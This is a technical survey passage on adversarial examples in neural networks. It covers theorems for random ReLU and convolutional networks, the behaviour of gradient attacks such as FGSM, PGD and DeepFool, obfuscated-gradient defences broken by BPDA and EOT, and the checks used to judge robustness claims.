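Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to any fixed number of hidden layers. Layer widths may now grow, shrink or stay equal, provided the smallest exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the largest. With probability $1 - \delta$, one gradient step of relative length at most $c\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/d}$ reverses the output's sign, and the new output is at least as large in absolute value as the original. The constant $c$ grows exponentially with depth.

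The proof separates the gradient change by layer. In the notation of the earlier sections, with $D_j$ for the mask of layer $j$,

$$\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \big(W_{\ell+1} D_\ell(x) W_\ell \cdots W_{j+1}\big)\,\big(D_j(x) - D_j(y)\big)\,\big(W_j D_{j-1}(y) \cdots W_1\big),$$

where both gradients are rows. Each term contains the units that switch in one layer, multiplied by their effect on the output and by the input's effect on them. If layer $j$ is not much wider than the narrowest layer before it, only a small fraction of its units can switch. The output depends on all its units about equally, so that fraction has little effect. If layer $j$ is much wider, the proof relies on cancellation, as in the two-layer case.

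The narrowest earlier layer matters because the bound has to hold for every $y$ near $x$. When a small ball of inputs passes through a narrow layer of $n$ units, its image has at most $n$ dimensions, so covering it takes far fewer grid points than covering the original ball. Bartlett and colleagues therefore start a new grid at each of these narrow layers.

The theorem is asymptotic and gives no guarantee for networks of practical size. Its proof requires the smallest width to be at least $(C\ell \ln d_{\max})^{240\ell}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ is an unspecified constant. For one hidden layer ($\ell = 1$), widths around 3,000 and $C = 1$, this minimum is about $10^{217}$.

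### Removing the limit on width

The upper limits on width left open whether extremely wide networks might be more robust. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) settled this by proving the one-step result for any fixed depth and a wide class of activations, provided only that every width tends to infinity with $d$.

The proof needs linearity only along the line the attack follows, not in a whole ball, so it avoids the grids. That line depends on the weights, which the proof handles by conditioning. In a two-layer network with first-layer matrix $W$, the masks depend on $W$ only through the vector $g = Wx$. Given $g$, the part of $W$ that acts on directions perpendicular to $x$ is still random and independent of the masks. The gradient reveals a little more about $W$, but we can condition on that too and redraw the rest.

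After the step, the vector of values entering the hidden units is

$$g' = (1 - \mu)\, g - \beta\, v - \gamma\, u .$$

Here $v$ is the gradient of the output with respect to those values, $u$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\mu$ and $\gamma$ tend to zero. The middle term shifts each unit slightly in the direction that moves the output towards the other sign. Each shift has a negligible effect alone, but over all the units they add up to a change of constant size. Montanari and Wu show by induction that the same three terms describe every layer of a deeper network.

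For two-layer networks, their proof also gives the limiting success rate of a gradient step of a given length. With the ReLU, a step of $\ell_2$ length $r$ flips the sign of the output with probability $P(|Z| < r)$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian. This probability is 68% for $r = 1$, 95% for $r = 2$ and 99.7% for $r = 3$, the same as for a random linear function. A step of length 3 is 5.4% of the length of a 32-by-32 colour image.

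Convergence to this limit may be slow. The explicit bound on the failure probability contains the term $d^{-1/4} + m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the width. When $d$ and $m$ are both 3,072, this term is 0.27, and the bound multiplies it by an unspecified constant.

### Very deep networks

All of these theorems fix the depth, and Bartlett and colleagues show that some limit on depth is necessary. Their network has at least $d^3$ hidden layers, all of the same very large width. With probability at least 0.9, the relative difference between its outputs at any two inputs of equal length is at most about $\sqrt{\log d/d}$. The output then has the same sign everywhere, so no adversarial example exists at any distance. This happens because each ReLU layer reduces the angle between two inputs, as described earlier.

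The gradient does not show that the decision boundary is missing. It still has a uniformly random direction, so the affine prediction still puts the boundary at a median distance of 0.67. Since there is no boundary, the gradient must change direction over distances of order $\sqrt{\log d/d}$, and the output must consist of many tiny slopes that do not add up to a change of answer. Montanari and Wu also expect random functions to become rougher with depth, which would make a single step less reliable even in networks where both answers are common.

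For handwritten digits, a depth of $d^3$ is about 480 million layers, but the contraction begins much earlier. In a wide random network without biases, the earlier angle formula implies that two random inputs get different answers about 16% of the time at depth 10 and about 3% at depth 100.

### Convolutional networks

Because a convolutional layer shares its weights, it has far fewer independent random entries than a fully connected one. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) avoids this problem with a symmetry argument. If the input has $n$ positions with $c$ channels each, applying the same rotation to the channel vector at every position has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights. Rotating these weights doesn't change their distribution, so a random network at a fixed input behaves like a fixed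 network at a randomly rotated input.

In high dimensions, any set that contains a fixed share of all rotations comes close to almost every rotation (an isoperimetric inequality). So if the network gives each answer on a fixed share of the rotated inputs, nearly every input is close to one with the opposite answer. For odd activations, where $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$, the shares are exactly one half, and the theorem holds whatever follows the first layer. With the ReLU, one answer can be rare, as in the very deep network above, so Daniely has to prove that both are common, and does so for constant depth.

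The argument proves that an adversarial example exists but gives no way to find it. The guaranteed relative distance is also not optimal. For a typical input with more positions than channels, it is about $1/c$, compared with $1/\sqrt{cn}$ for a random linear function. The argument also requires the number of channels to grow faster than $\log(nc)$, while a colour image has only three channels.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows that a single gradient step can reach the optimal distance. If every input entry is at most 1 in absolute value, a step of constant length flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. The theorem assumes constant depth, limited growth in the number of channels from layer to layer, and at least a constant times $\log n$ channels throughout.

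The proof bounds the gradient change by a product of three factors. The first depends on the largest single entry of the gradient, which tends to zero as the image grows. The second depends on the largest singular values of the convolutional layers. A Fourier transform splits each layer into small independent blocks, one for each spatial frequency, and standard random matrix bounds apply to every block. The third depends on how much the activation's slope changes along the step, and here the proof assumes a twice-differentiable activation. The theorem therefore covers smooth variants of the ReLU but not the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. The 2026 paper conjectures that similar ideas would work for the ReLU, but it does not prove the one-step result for random convolutional ReLU networks.

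### How close the boundary can be

These theorems give only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) proves the matching lower bound. In the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, with high probability no point of the decision boundary lies closer to $x$ than about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds in every $\ell_p$ norm and covers convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling by summation.

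In this limit the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so $f$ is a Gaussian process. The proof uses the typical size of $f(x)$ and bounds how much $f$ can differ from $f(x)$ anywhere in a small ball around $x$. The resulting bound has the right rate but loose constants. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, it guarantees with 90% confidence that the boundary is at least 0.0008 away in $\ell_2$. For a random linear function, the boundary is at least 0.13 away with the same confidence.

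A second bound shows, with 90% confidence, that an input can move at least 6% of its length in a direction chosen without looking at the weights before the answer changes. This holds at any input dimension. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the distance is about 24, whereas a gradient step of length 2 changes the answer of 95% of wide two-layer networks.

### The success rate of one sign step

The theorems so far measure steps in $\ell_2$ and mostly leave their constants unspecified. Kumano and colleagues give an explicit formula for the success rate of FGSM, based on their independent Gaussian distributions for the Jacobian and the offset. If $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$, the output is Gaussian with variance

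$$s^2 = \omega^L + \alpha\sigma_b^2 \sum_{k=1}^{L} \omega^{k-1},$$

and if the step stays inside one linear region, it changes the output by $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\omega^L d/\pi}$. The sign flips when this exceeds $|f(x)|$, which happens with probability

$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{\omega^L d}{\pi s^2}}\right).$$

The function erf rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows from zero. For a ReLU network with $\omega = 1$, depth 10 and bias variance 0.01, $s^2$ is 1.05. The second column below gives the formula's result for $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a common budget for images:

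| Inputs $d$ | Formula, one region | Estimate with switching units |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (greyscale, 28 by 28) | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 3,072 (colour, 32 by 32) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 150,528 (colour, 224 by 224) | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The figures depend on the assumed length of the input. When pixels run from 0 to 1, an image vector is shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, so the output is smaller. With a typical pixel value of 0.5, the formula gives 0.80 and 0.99 for the first two rows.

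The single-region assumption fails at all of these sizes. The step is $\varepsilon$ times as long as the input, or about 3% of its length, so it turns the vector entering the first layer by about 0.031 radians. A unit switches when its boundary falls within that angle, which happens with probability $0.031/\pi$, or about 1%. At width 5,000, about 50 units switch in each layer and about 500 in the whole network.

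Taking a smaller step does not make the assumption hold. Flipping the answers of half the networks requires $\varepsilon$ to be about $0.87/\sqrt{d}$, but switching fewer than one unit on average requires it to be below $\pi/(NL)$, where $N$ is the width. Both conditions can hold only if the network has fewer than about $3.6\sqrt{d}$ hidden units in total. For a 32-by-32 colour image, that limit is about 200 units, while the Gaussian theory requires thousands in each layer.

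The formula is still a good approximation at depth 10 because the attack requires only that the gradient stay nearly constant, even if the mask changes. The effect of switching units can be estimated directly in an infinitely wide network, where the output and its gradient are jointly Gaussian. On average, switching multiplies the output change by the product of the factors $1 - \theta_\ell/\pi$ that gave the correlation between Jacobians at two inputs, here the original and the perturbed one. This product is about 0.91 at depth 10, which gives the last column of the table, and about 0.46 at depth 100. For a network of depth 100 with 3,072 inputs, the formula gives a success rate of 0.74, but accounting for switching units lowers the estimate to 0.40. The single-region formula becomes less accurate with depth, which is consistent with the failure of gradient steps in extremely deep networks.

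### From random networks to useful ones

Because a random network has not learned any correct answers, an adversarial perturbation here is a small change to the input that flips the sign of the output. Such changes exist for nearly all random networks of moderate depth, so this kind of fragility doesn't require overfitting or misleading patterns in the training data. Daniely and Schacham stress that their result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some other classifier would resist every small perturbation, so in those cases the fragility comes from the network rather than the task.

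But a result about most weights may not apply to trained weights, which are a tiny and highly unusual subset of all possible weights. Some trained networks could therefore be robust. The proofs also fix the input before drawing the weights at random, whereas training adjusts the weights to particular images. The gradient at a training image therefore no longer has a uniformly random direction, and the ratio $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ can be much larger or smaller than 1.

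Experiments suggest that ordinary training does not greatly change the distance from an input to the decision boundary. De Palma and colleagues found that this distance was almost the same in networks trained on handwritten digits as in random ones. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, training reduced it by a factor of about three. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to separate odd digits from even ones, with images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units.

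A trained network might be fragile for reasons unrelated to near-linearity, so similar distances do not prove a common cause. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of their random starting point. De Palma and colleagues extend their lower bound to one kind of trained network, a classifier fitted by Bayesian inference, but only if the labels come from a random network of the same architecture.

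## When does the gradient at the input mislead an attack?

A gradient computed at $x$ can mislead an attacker for two reasons. The perturbation may cross into linear regions with a different Jacobian, where the best direction at $x$ is no longer best. The gradient may also be zero or otherwise uninformative at $x$ itself. In either case, the attack can fail even though damaging perturbations exist, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

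### What changes when one unit switches

Suppose the perturbation crosses a boundary where only unit $k$ of layer $j$ switches. Split the Jacobian around that layer's mask:

$$J = A\,D_j\,B, \qquad A = W_L D_{L-1} \cdots W_{j+1}, \qquad B = W_j D_{j-1} \cdots W_1 .$$

The other masks stay the same, so $A$ and $B$ do too. In $D_j$ only the $k$th diagonal entry changes, which gives

$$J_{\text{after}} - J_{\text{before}} = \pm\, a\, b^\top ,$$

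where $a$, the $k$th column of $A$, is the unit's effect on the outputs and $b^\top$, the $k$th row of $B$, is the inputs' effect on the unit. This is the rank-one term mentioned earlier. The sign is positive if the unit switches on and negative if it switches off. Since $b$ is perpendicular to the boundary, the two Jacobians differ only for movement across the boundary and agree for movement along it.

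With one output, $a$ is a single number. If the attack moves in a unit direction $u$ and the unit switches after a distance $t_0$, then at a larger distance $t$ the output differs from the original prediction by

$$a\,|b \cdot u|\,(t - t_0),$$

provided nothing else switches. The formula is the same whether the unit switches on or off. A unit that raises the output therefore always hinders an attacker who is trying to lower it, and a unit that lowers the output always helps.

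In the earlier example with three hidden units, the Jacobian at $(1, 0.5)$ is $(-1, 3)$, so the output falls fastest along $(1, -3)$, at 3.16 per unit length. Unit 1 switches off after a distance of 1.26 in that direction. Its outgoing weight is 1 and its incoming weights are $(1, 2)$, so the Jacobian changes to $(-1, 3) - (1, 2) = (-2, 1)$. The original direction now lowers the output by only 1.58 per unit length, while the new best direction, $(2, -1)$, lowers it by 2.24.

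That switch doesn't matter in the original network because the output changes sign first, at a distance of 0.158. Now add 4.5 to the output, which changes neither the masks nor the Jacobian. The output at $(1, 0.5)$ becomes 5, and the distance to the decision boundary estimated from the gradient becomes 1.58, which is past the switch. After a step of that length, the output is still 0.5. An attacker who continues in the same direction reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.90 from the input, although the nearest boundary point is 1.61 from the input.

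### How far the gradient stays useful

The gradient at the input may stay useful across many linear regions, even if each region is tiny. In the wide random network of depth 10 from earlier, a sign step of $8/255$ switches about 500 units, but the original gradient still predicts the change in the output fairly well. Each switch adds an error of $a\,|b \cdot u|\,(t - t_0)$, and in a random network $a$ is positive about as often as negative, so the errors largely cancel. Bartlett and colleagues bound the gradient change over a displacement $v$ by an expression of the form $\kappa + \phi(\|v\|)$. The constant $\kappa$ allows for jumps in the gradient at even the smallest displacement, and it shrinks as the network gets wider.

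Training can upset this cancellation, so the useful range in trained networks has to be measured. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured it for seven image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector of features. Only one of them, ResNet-50, is piecewise linear. The others are two ConvNeXt networks, which use smooth activations, and four transformers.

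Each of 1,000 photographs was perturbed in 2,048 random directions, and the change in the features was compared with the Jacobian's prediction. The departure scale is the smallest perturbation size tested at which the mean squared change differs from the prediction by more than about 10%, or the average cosine between the actual and predicted changes drops below 0.9. Sizes are in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square pixel change of one step on the 0–255 scale.

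The median departure scale was 0.15 grey levels for ResNet-50 and ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 across the seven encoders. It was even smaller along the leading singular direction $v_1$, which the Jacobian stretches most. ResNet-50's median along $v_1$ was at or below the smallest size tested, 0.0066 grey levels. At 1.17 grey levels along $v_1$, every encoder's features moved less than a fifth as far as predicted. Random perturbations of intermediate size changed the features more than predicted, with the squared change peaking at 1.3 times the prediction for ResNet-50 and 8 times for CLIP. The Jacobian therefore overestimates the advantage of perturbations along $v_1$ over random ones at realistic sizes.

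Some of this is present before training. The median departure scale was 0.26 grey levels in an untrained ResNet-50 and 13.2 in the untrained ConvNeXt-T, where it fell to 0.12 after training. In smaller untrained ResNets of 8 to 218 layers, the scale was inversely proportional to depth, consistent with the earlier finding that the single-region formula gets worse in deeper random networks. After training, it was nearly the same at every depth. Adversarial training barely lengthened the scale, with medians of 0.20 to 0.23 in versions of ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations.

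A common attack budget of $8/255$ lets every pixel change by 8 grey levels, more than 50 times ResNet-50's departure scale. But a prediction that is off by 10% can still be a good guide for an attacker. Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that moves each image by 0.357 grey levels along the sign of a gradient, much as FGSM does. In four classifiers, two of them versions of ResNet-50, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the score's change for at least 97.8% of images, even though the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted one.

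### Recomputing the gradient

An attacker can deal with changing masks by taking several steps and recomputing the gradient after each. DeepFool does this, with each step going to the nearest predicted boundary plus an overshoot of 2%.

In the modified example, DeepFool's first step without the overshoot ends at $(1.5, -1)$, where the output is 0.5 and the Jacobian is $(-2, 1)$. The second step, $(0.2, -0.1)$, brings the output to zero. The total perturbation is $(0.7, -1.6)$, with length 1.75, which is 8% longer than the shortest possible perturbation. Continuing in the original direction gave one 18% longer than the shortest. DeepFool does not find the shortest perturbation because it adds later steps to the first without revising it.

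Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the same process in the four classifiers. DeepFool's first step had a median size of 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels, depending on the model, and was longer than the departure scale along its own direction for 77% to 90% of images. The step changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images. It was still usually a good step, closing the score gap by a median of 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, but because it aims only 2% past the predicted boundary, even a small shortfall makes it fail.

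Further steps usually made up the difference. The median number of iterations was one when the first step was no longer than the departure scale, and three or four when it was more than ten times that scale. The final perturbation was typically within 0.6% of the minimum length needed to change the label in its direction, though a shorter perturbation in another direction may also change it.

PGD also recomputes the gradient, but moves by a fixed amount instead of estimating the distance to a boundary. Jin and colleagues use a variant that rebuilds the exact affine map from the masks at every step. They take steps as small as $10^{-5}$ because a longer step may activate different units.

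### When PGD goes round in circles

Recomputing the gradient does not guarantee progress. Doldo, Everett and colleagues found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) that PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget often returns to a perturbation it has already tried. Each step of standard PGD depends only on the current perturbation, so from then on the attack repeats the same sequence.

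The sign step makes such repeats possible. If PGD starts from the original image with steps of $\varepsilon/4$, each pixel's change can take only nine values, from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, ignoring the limits on the pixel range. The number of possible perturbations is finite, so PGD must eventually succeed or repeat itself. This often takes a few dozen steps, though it could in principle take an astronomical number. For example, a pixel's derivative may be positive on one side of a region boundary and negative on the other, so PGD moves the pixel up and down in turn. Doldo and colleagues often saw the perturbation alternate between two points on the edge of the budget.

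One version of PGD stops as soon as a perturbation recurs. On 12 networks trained to resist attacks, with up to 1,000 steps per image, it gave exactly the same robust accuracy as ordinary PGD. It needed 42% to 92% fewer steps on the five ImageNet models, while on the seven models for the smaller CIFAR images the reduction ranged from under 2% to 96%. Both versions stopped as soon as an attack succeeded, which typically took three steps, so nearly all the reduction came from images that PGD failed to break.

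Once a run of PGD enters a cycle, it will never succeed, but the image may still be vulnerable. The attacker can stop there and use the remaining steps to start again from a random point inside the budget. In tests with 500 steps on the seven CIFAR models, such restarts lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. Using different attacks made a larger difference. Compared with a public benchmark's ensemble of attacks, standard PGD gave robust accuracies up to 7 points higher on CIFAR-100, up to 3 points higher on CIFAR-10, and within 1 point on all but one of the ImageNet models.

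The same tests included Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size and uses momentum partly to avoid cycles. It was weaker than plain PGD on five of the seven models, by as much as 11 points. Gaps this large are surprising, and Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with a single loss and no tuning, so this is weak evidence against the method in general. The comparison still shows how much a result can depend on which gradient attack is used.

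### Zero and saturated gradients

Recomputing the gradient does not help if it contains no information. The simplest case is a layer with no active units. In the modified example, all three hidden units are inactive at $(-1, -1.5)$, so the Jacobian is zero and the output is 4.5. FGSM and PGD do not move from this point. But the step $(2, -1)$ switches on the second unit and brings the output to zero.

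The loss can also hide a perfectly good Jacobian. With two classes and a margin $m$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1 + e^m}\,(J_k - J_y)^\top ,$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $k$ is the other. At a margin of 20 the factor in front is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. In exact arithmetic this would not affect a sign step, which depends only on the direction. But in 32-bit arithmetic, once the margin exceeds about 17, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1. The term $J_y$ then drops out and the computed gradient points in the wrong direction. Above a margin of about 100, the whole gradient rounds to zero.

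Someone could defeat an attack that follows the loss gradient by multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1,000. The network's answers and the true distances to its decision boundaries would stay the same, but the loss would saturate on most images. An attacker can avoid this by following the gradient of the score difference, which is $J_k - J_y$ up to scale, whatever the margin.

Preprocessing can also remove the gradient or make it unreliable. If a defence rounds pixel values or compresses the image before classification, the output is constant between rounding thresholds and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the defence transforms the image at random, each gradient is computed for one random draw and may be inaccurate for the next.

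### Defences that relied on uninformative gradients

Many early defences used one of these mechanisms. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the problem as "obfuscated gradients" and introduced an attack called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the defence as usual to compute the output, but replaces the derivative of the preprocessing step with that of a simple substitute, often the identity. The substitute works because preprocessing usually returns an image close to the original. Against randomised defences, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws.

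In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) cite five defences from 2017 and 2018 that relied on obfuscated gradients and that BPDA overcame. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tested JPEG compression as a defence for an ImageNet classifier against attacks with a budget of $4/255$. Robust accuracy was 41% against PGD that ignored the compression and zero against PGD with BPDA and EOT. For BaRT, which applies random blurs, noise and colour shifts, the same change of attack lowered robust accuracy from 23–31% to 5–11% across four classifiers.

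### Are piecewise-constant models immune?

The idea that a missing gradient gives protection still appears in new work. *Soft Learning* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) combines models of several types by a weighted average and claims "partial adversarial immunity" for the combination. Some of the models, such as decision trees, are piecewise constant. A tree compares features with thresholds, so its output changes only when a feature crosses one, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Under the paper's theorem, the combined answer does not change if piecewise-constant models hold more than half the weight and agree on the correct class, and the perturbation is too small to move the input out of any of these models' regions of constant output.

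If a perturbation leaves the input in the same cells, those models' outputs stay the same however the attacker chose it, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the zero gradient. The protection depends entirely on the size of the cells, for which the theorem gives no useful figure. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation must be small relative to the cells, and that query-only attacks and attacks transferred from another model remain possible.

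The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that models that agree on a class each give it a probability of 1. If these models hold 60% of the weight but give the correct class a probability of only 0.6, they contribute 0.36 to it, while the remaining models can contribute up to 0.4 to a wrong class.

Experiments on tree ensembles show that a zero gradient offers little protection. Chen and colleagues attacked boosted trees trained on small images of digits and clothing. Their main attack picks a direction, finds the distance to the decision boundary by binary search, and then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. The model's output changes in jumps, but the distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so the search can make progress without a gradient. The attack found perturbations that looked like imperceptible noise and were similar in size to the exact minimum, which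 a much slower method computes. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) later reported a faster search that, on ten datasets, found smaller perturbations than earlier approximate attacks.

An attack that has no access to the gradient can also be misled if it estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested two attacks on boosted trees that detect phishing websites. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time, while Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. Accuracy, averaged over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, was 0.98 under ZOO, almost the same as without an attack. It was 0.36 under Square Attack, which used fewer queries per input (150, compared with 980 for ZOO). Giving ZOO up to ten times as many steps made no difference, because the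 gradient it estimates is zero. The study used only 300 test examples and a single run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Gradients that point in different directions

Guesmi and Shafique's defence, DRIFT, places four small trainable filters in front of a fixed classifier and applies them at random. Training penalises the squared cosine between the gradients computed through different filters, so a perturbation that works through one filter should do little through another. DRIFT does not remove the gradient, but an attacker who averages over the filters should get a weak signal.

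Their theorem covers only a perturbation computed for a single filter, but an attacker can target all four filters at once. If the four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a perturbation along their sum does half as much damage through each filter as the best perturbation for that filter alone, since $1/\sqrt{4} = 1/2$. In high dimensions, one perturbation can therefore work against all the filters even when their gradients are perpendicular. The theorem also bounds the chance of transfer by the squared cosine, whereas the first-order effect on the loss is proportional to the cosine. At a cosine of 0.1, the effect is 10% of its maximum, while the squared cosine is only 1%.

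The experiments are more demanding than the theorem, because EOT does average over the filters. The results for the classifier ResNet-v2, with a budget of $4/255$, were:

| Attack | Accuracy with DRIFT |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| PGD, unaware of the filters | 76.2% |
| VMI-FGSM, unaware of the filters | 53.4% |
| PGD with EOT | 53.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 50.1% |
| PGD with BPDA and EOT | 60.2% |

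These accuracies are far above those of the other defences in the same tests, but there are reasons to doubt them. VMI-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer between models, did as well with no information about the filters as PGD did with full information, which suggests that the PGD attack was weak. Adding BPDA also weakened the attack on all four classifiers tested. DRIFT's filters are differentiable, so BPDA only replaces a correct derivative with a cruder one. The relevant figures are therefore those for EOT alone.

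The size of the budget is another reason for doubt. For the ordinary ImageNet classifiers that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, a DeepFool step of about a tenth of a grey level typically closed most of the score gap. The budget here was 4 grey levels, at least 30 times as much, so halving the damage should not be enough to protect a classifier. The filters would also have to make the classifier harder to attack through each filter separately. But when Guesmi and Shafique removed the two terms that separate the gradients and kept the training on adversarial images, accuracy under PGD with EOT fell to 3.7%. So the gain came from terms that change the gradients' directions but do not directly limit their size.

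Guesmi and Shafique also ran two checks for gradient masking. In the first, they compared the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss along random directions of length 1. The median mismatch was 0.005 to 0.008, which they took as a sign that the gradients were informative. But the gradients had a median length of 1.67, and in a 224-by-224 colour image the slope along a random direction is typically only about $1/388$ of the gradient's length, or 0.004 here. The typical mismatch was therefore at least as large as the slope they were checking.

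The second check plotted the loss around an image. The loss looked smooth and almost flat, but the plot only covered changes of up to about 0.01 grey levels, some 400 times smaller than the attack budget. Neither check can show whether the gradient is a useful guide over the distance an attack covers. A stronger attack on all four filters together could lower DRIFT's robust accuracy considerably, though the results do not prove that DRIFT fails.

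### How to check a robustness result

Any attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. Evaluators therefore look for signs that an attack failed for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness.

The attack first needs enough steps of a sensible size. Rajhans and Khawarev found that FGSM did more damage than PGD to a small ReLU network that detects phishing. Average accuracy was 0.61 under FGSM and 0.73 under PGD. Their PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, so it could move each feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM used the full budget of up to 0.3. They traced the result to the step size. When a single step beats many, the attack is usually badly configured or the gradient is misleading, and training on single-step attacks can cause misleading gradients. Doldo and colleagues follow the standard advice to allow at least 1,000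 steps, but once an attack enters a cycle, more steps from the same start are useless.

Random restarts can help when an attack begins where the gradient is zero, as long as some starting points have active units. Changing the loss helps when cross-entropy is saturated. For example, AutoAttack includes a loss that divides one score difference by another, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change the loss.

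Attacks that do not use the model's gradient provide a further test. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) lists the main options as finite differences, random sampling and gradient-free optimisers such as genetic algorithms. The results for ZOO show why finite differences alone are not enough. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason, and its software warns the user if Square Attack succeeds on images where the gradient attacks failed. It also warns about zero gradients and random outputs. Another warning sign is that a strong collection of attacks does worse than a simpler attack. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests of DiffPure, which cleans images with a generative model, accuracy was 36% under PGD with EOT but 41% under AutoAttack with EOT.

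No standard package can cover every defence, so the most informative test is an attack designed for the defence in question. An attack on JPEG compression should replace the derivative of the rounding step, and an attack on random filters should optimise one perturbation against all of them. Such attacks can be impractical to run. Guesmi and Shafique could not run BPDA with EOT against DiffPure because it needed too much memory, so the 36% may still be too high.

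## How does ordinary training change the attack directions?

The Gaussian description of the Jacobian assumes that the weights are independent of each other and of the input, but training breaks both assumptions. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the incoming weights of every first-layer unit, so those weights come to resemble the data. Gradient descent also adjusts all the layers to reduce the same loss, which makes them depend on each other. The masks at a training image depend on weights that the image helped to shape. An attack direction in a trained network therefore reflects the data as well as the random starting point.

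### How the random-network predictions drift

Kumano and colleagues tracked their bounds on the output change while networks trained normally on MNIST's handwritten digits. The networks had three layers of width 10,000 and ten outputs, and the attack budget was 0.1. Training ran for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Budget $p$ | Output norm $q$ | Bound at initialisation | During training |
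|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.011 | broadly holds |
| 2 | 2 | 0.111 | gap widens |
| 2 | $\infty$ | 0.100 | gap widens |
| $\infty$ | $\infty$ | 2.23 | gap widens |

In the last three rows, the measured changes stayed within about 20% of the bound. But the run was short and used a small learning rate, and Kumano and colleagues consider a tight bound for fully trained networks an open problem.

The bound depends on the weights only through their mean square, so a change that matters to an attacker may barely affect it. Suppose training adds $\pm 0.0001$ to every entry of a 10,000-by-10,000 weight matrix, in a pattern of rank one. The random entries have a typical size of 0.014, so the mean square rises by only 0.005%. Yet the added matrix multiplies the length of vectors along one direction by 1, compared with about 1.4 for the random matrix acting on a typical vector. The gradient of the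 loss on a single example with respect to a weight matrix also has rank one, so training can easily build up changes of this kind.

### The solutions that long training prefers

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of these solutions rather than others, without any explicit penalty. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reviews a result that describes this bias precisely for classifiers with one output $f$, labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and the logistic loss. The result applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no residual connections and no biases beyond the first layer.

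If gradient flow reaches a small enough loss in such a network, the loss then tends to zero and the parameters $\theta$ grow without limit. Their direction converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training input } x_i .$$

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, as a point with zero gradient does in an unconstrained problem. It may not be even a local minimum.

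For a linear classifier, this bias favours robustness because, among weight vectors that give every example a score of at least 1, the shortest one puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. In a network with hidden units, the smallest parameters do not necessarily give the most distant boundary.

### When smaller weights mean less robustness

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the difference with $d$ perpendicular training inputs $x_i$, each of length $\sqrt d$. Half have the label $+1$ and half $-1$. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per input, fit these labels exactly:

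$$f_{\text{bias}}(x) = \sum_j y_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big(\frac{2\,x_j \cdot x}{d} - 1\Big), \qquad f_{\text{plain}}(x) = \sum_j y_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big(\frac{x_j \cdot x}{d}\Big).$$

At each training input, one unit outputs 1 and the others output 0. In $f_{\text{bias}}$ the other units receive $-1$, so a perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/2$ cannot switch any of them on or switch the active unit off. In $f_{\text{plain}}$ the other units receive 0, so a small step towards all the inputs of the opposite class switches on $d/2$ units, and their small contributions add up. A perturbation of length $2\sqrt 2$ changes the output from 1 to $-1$, however large $d$ is.

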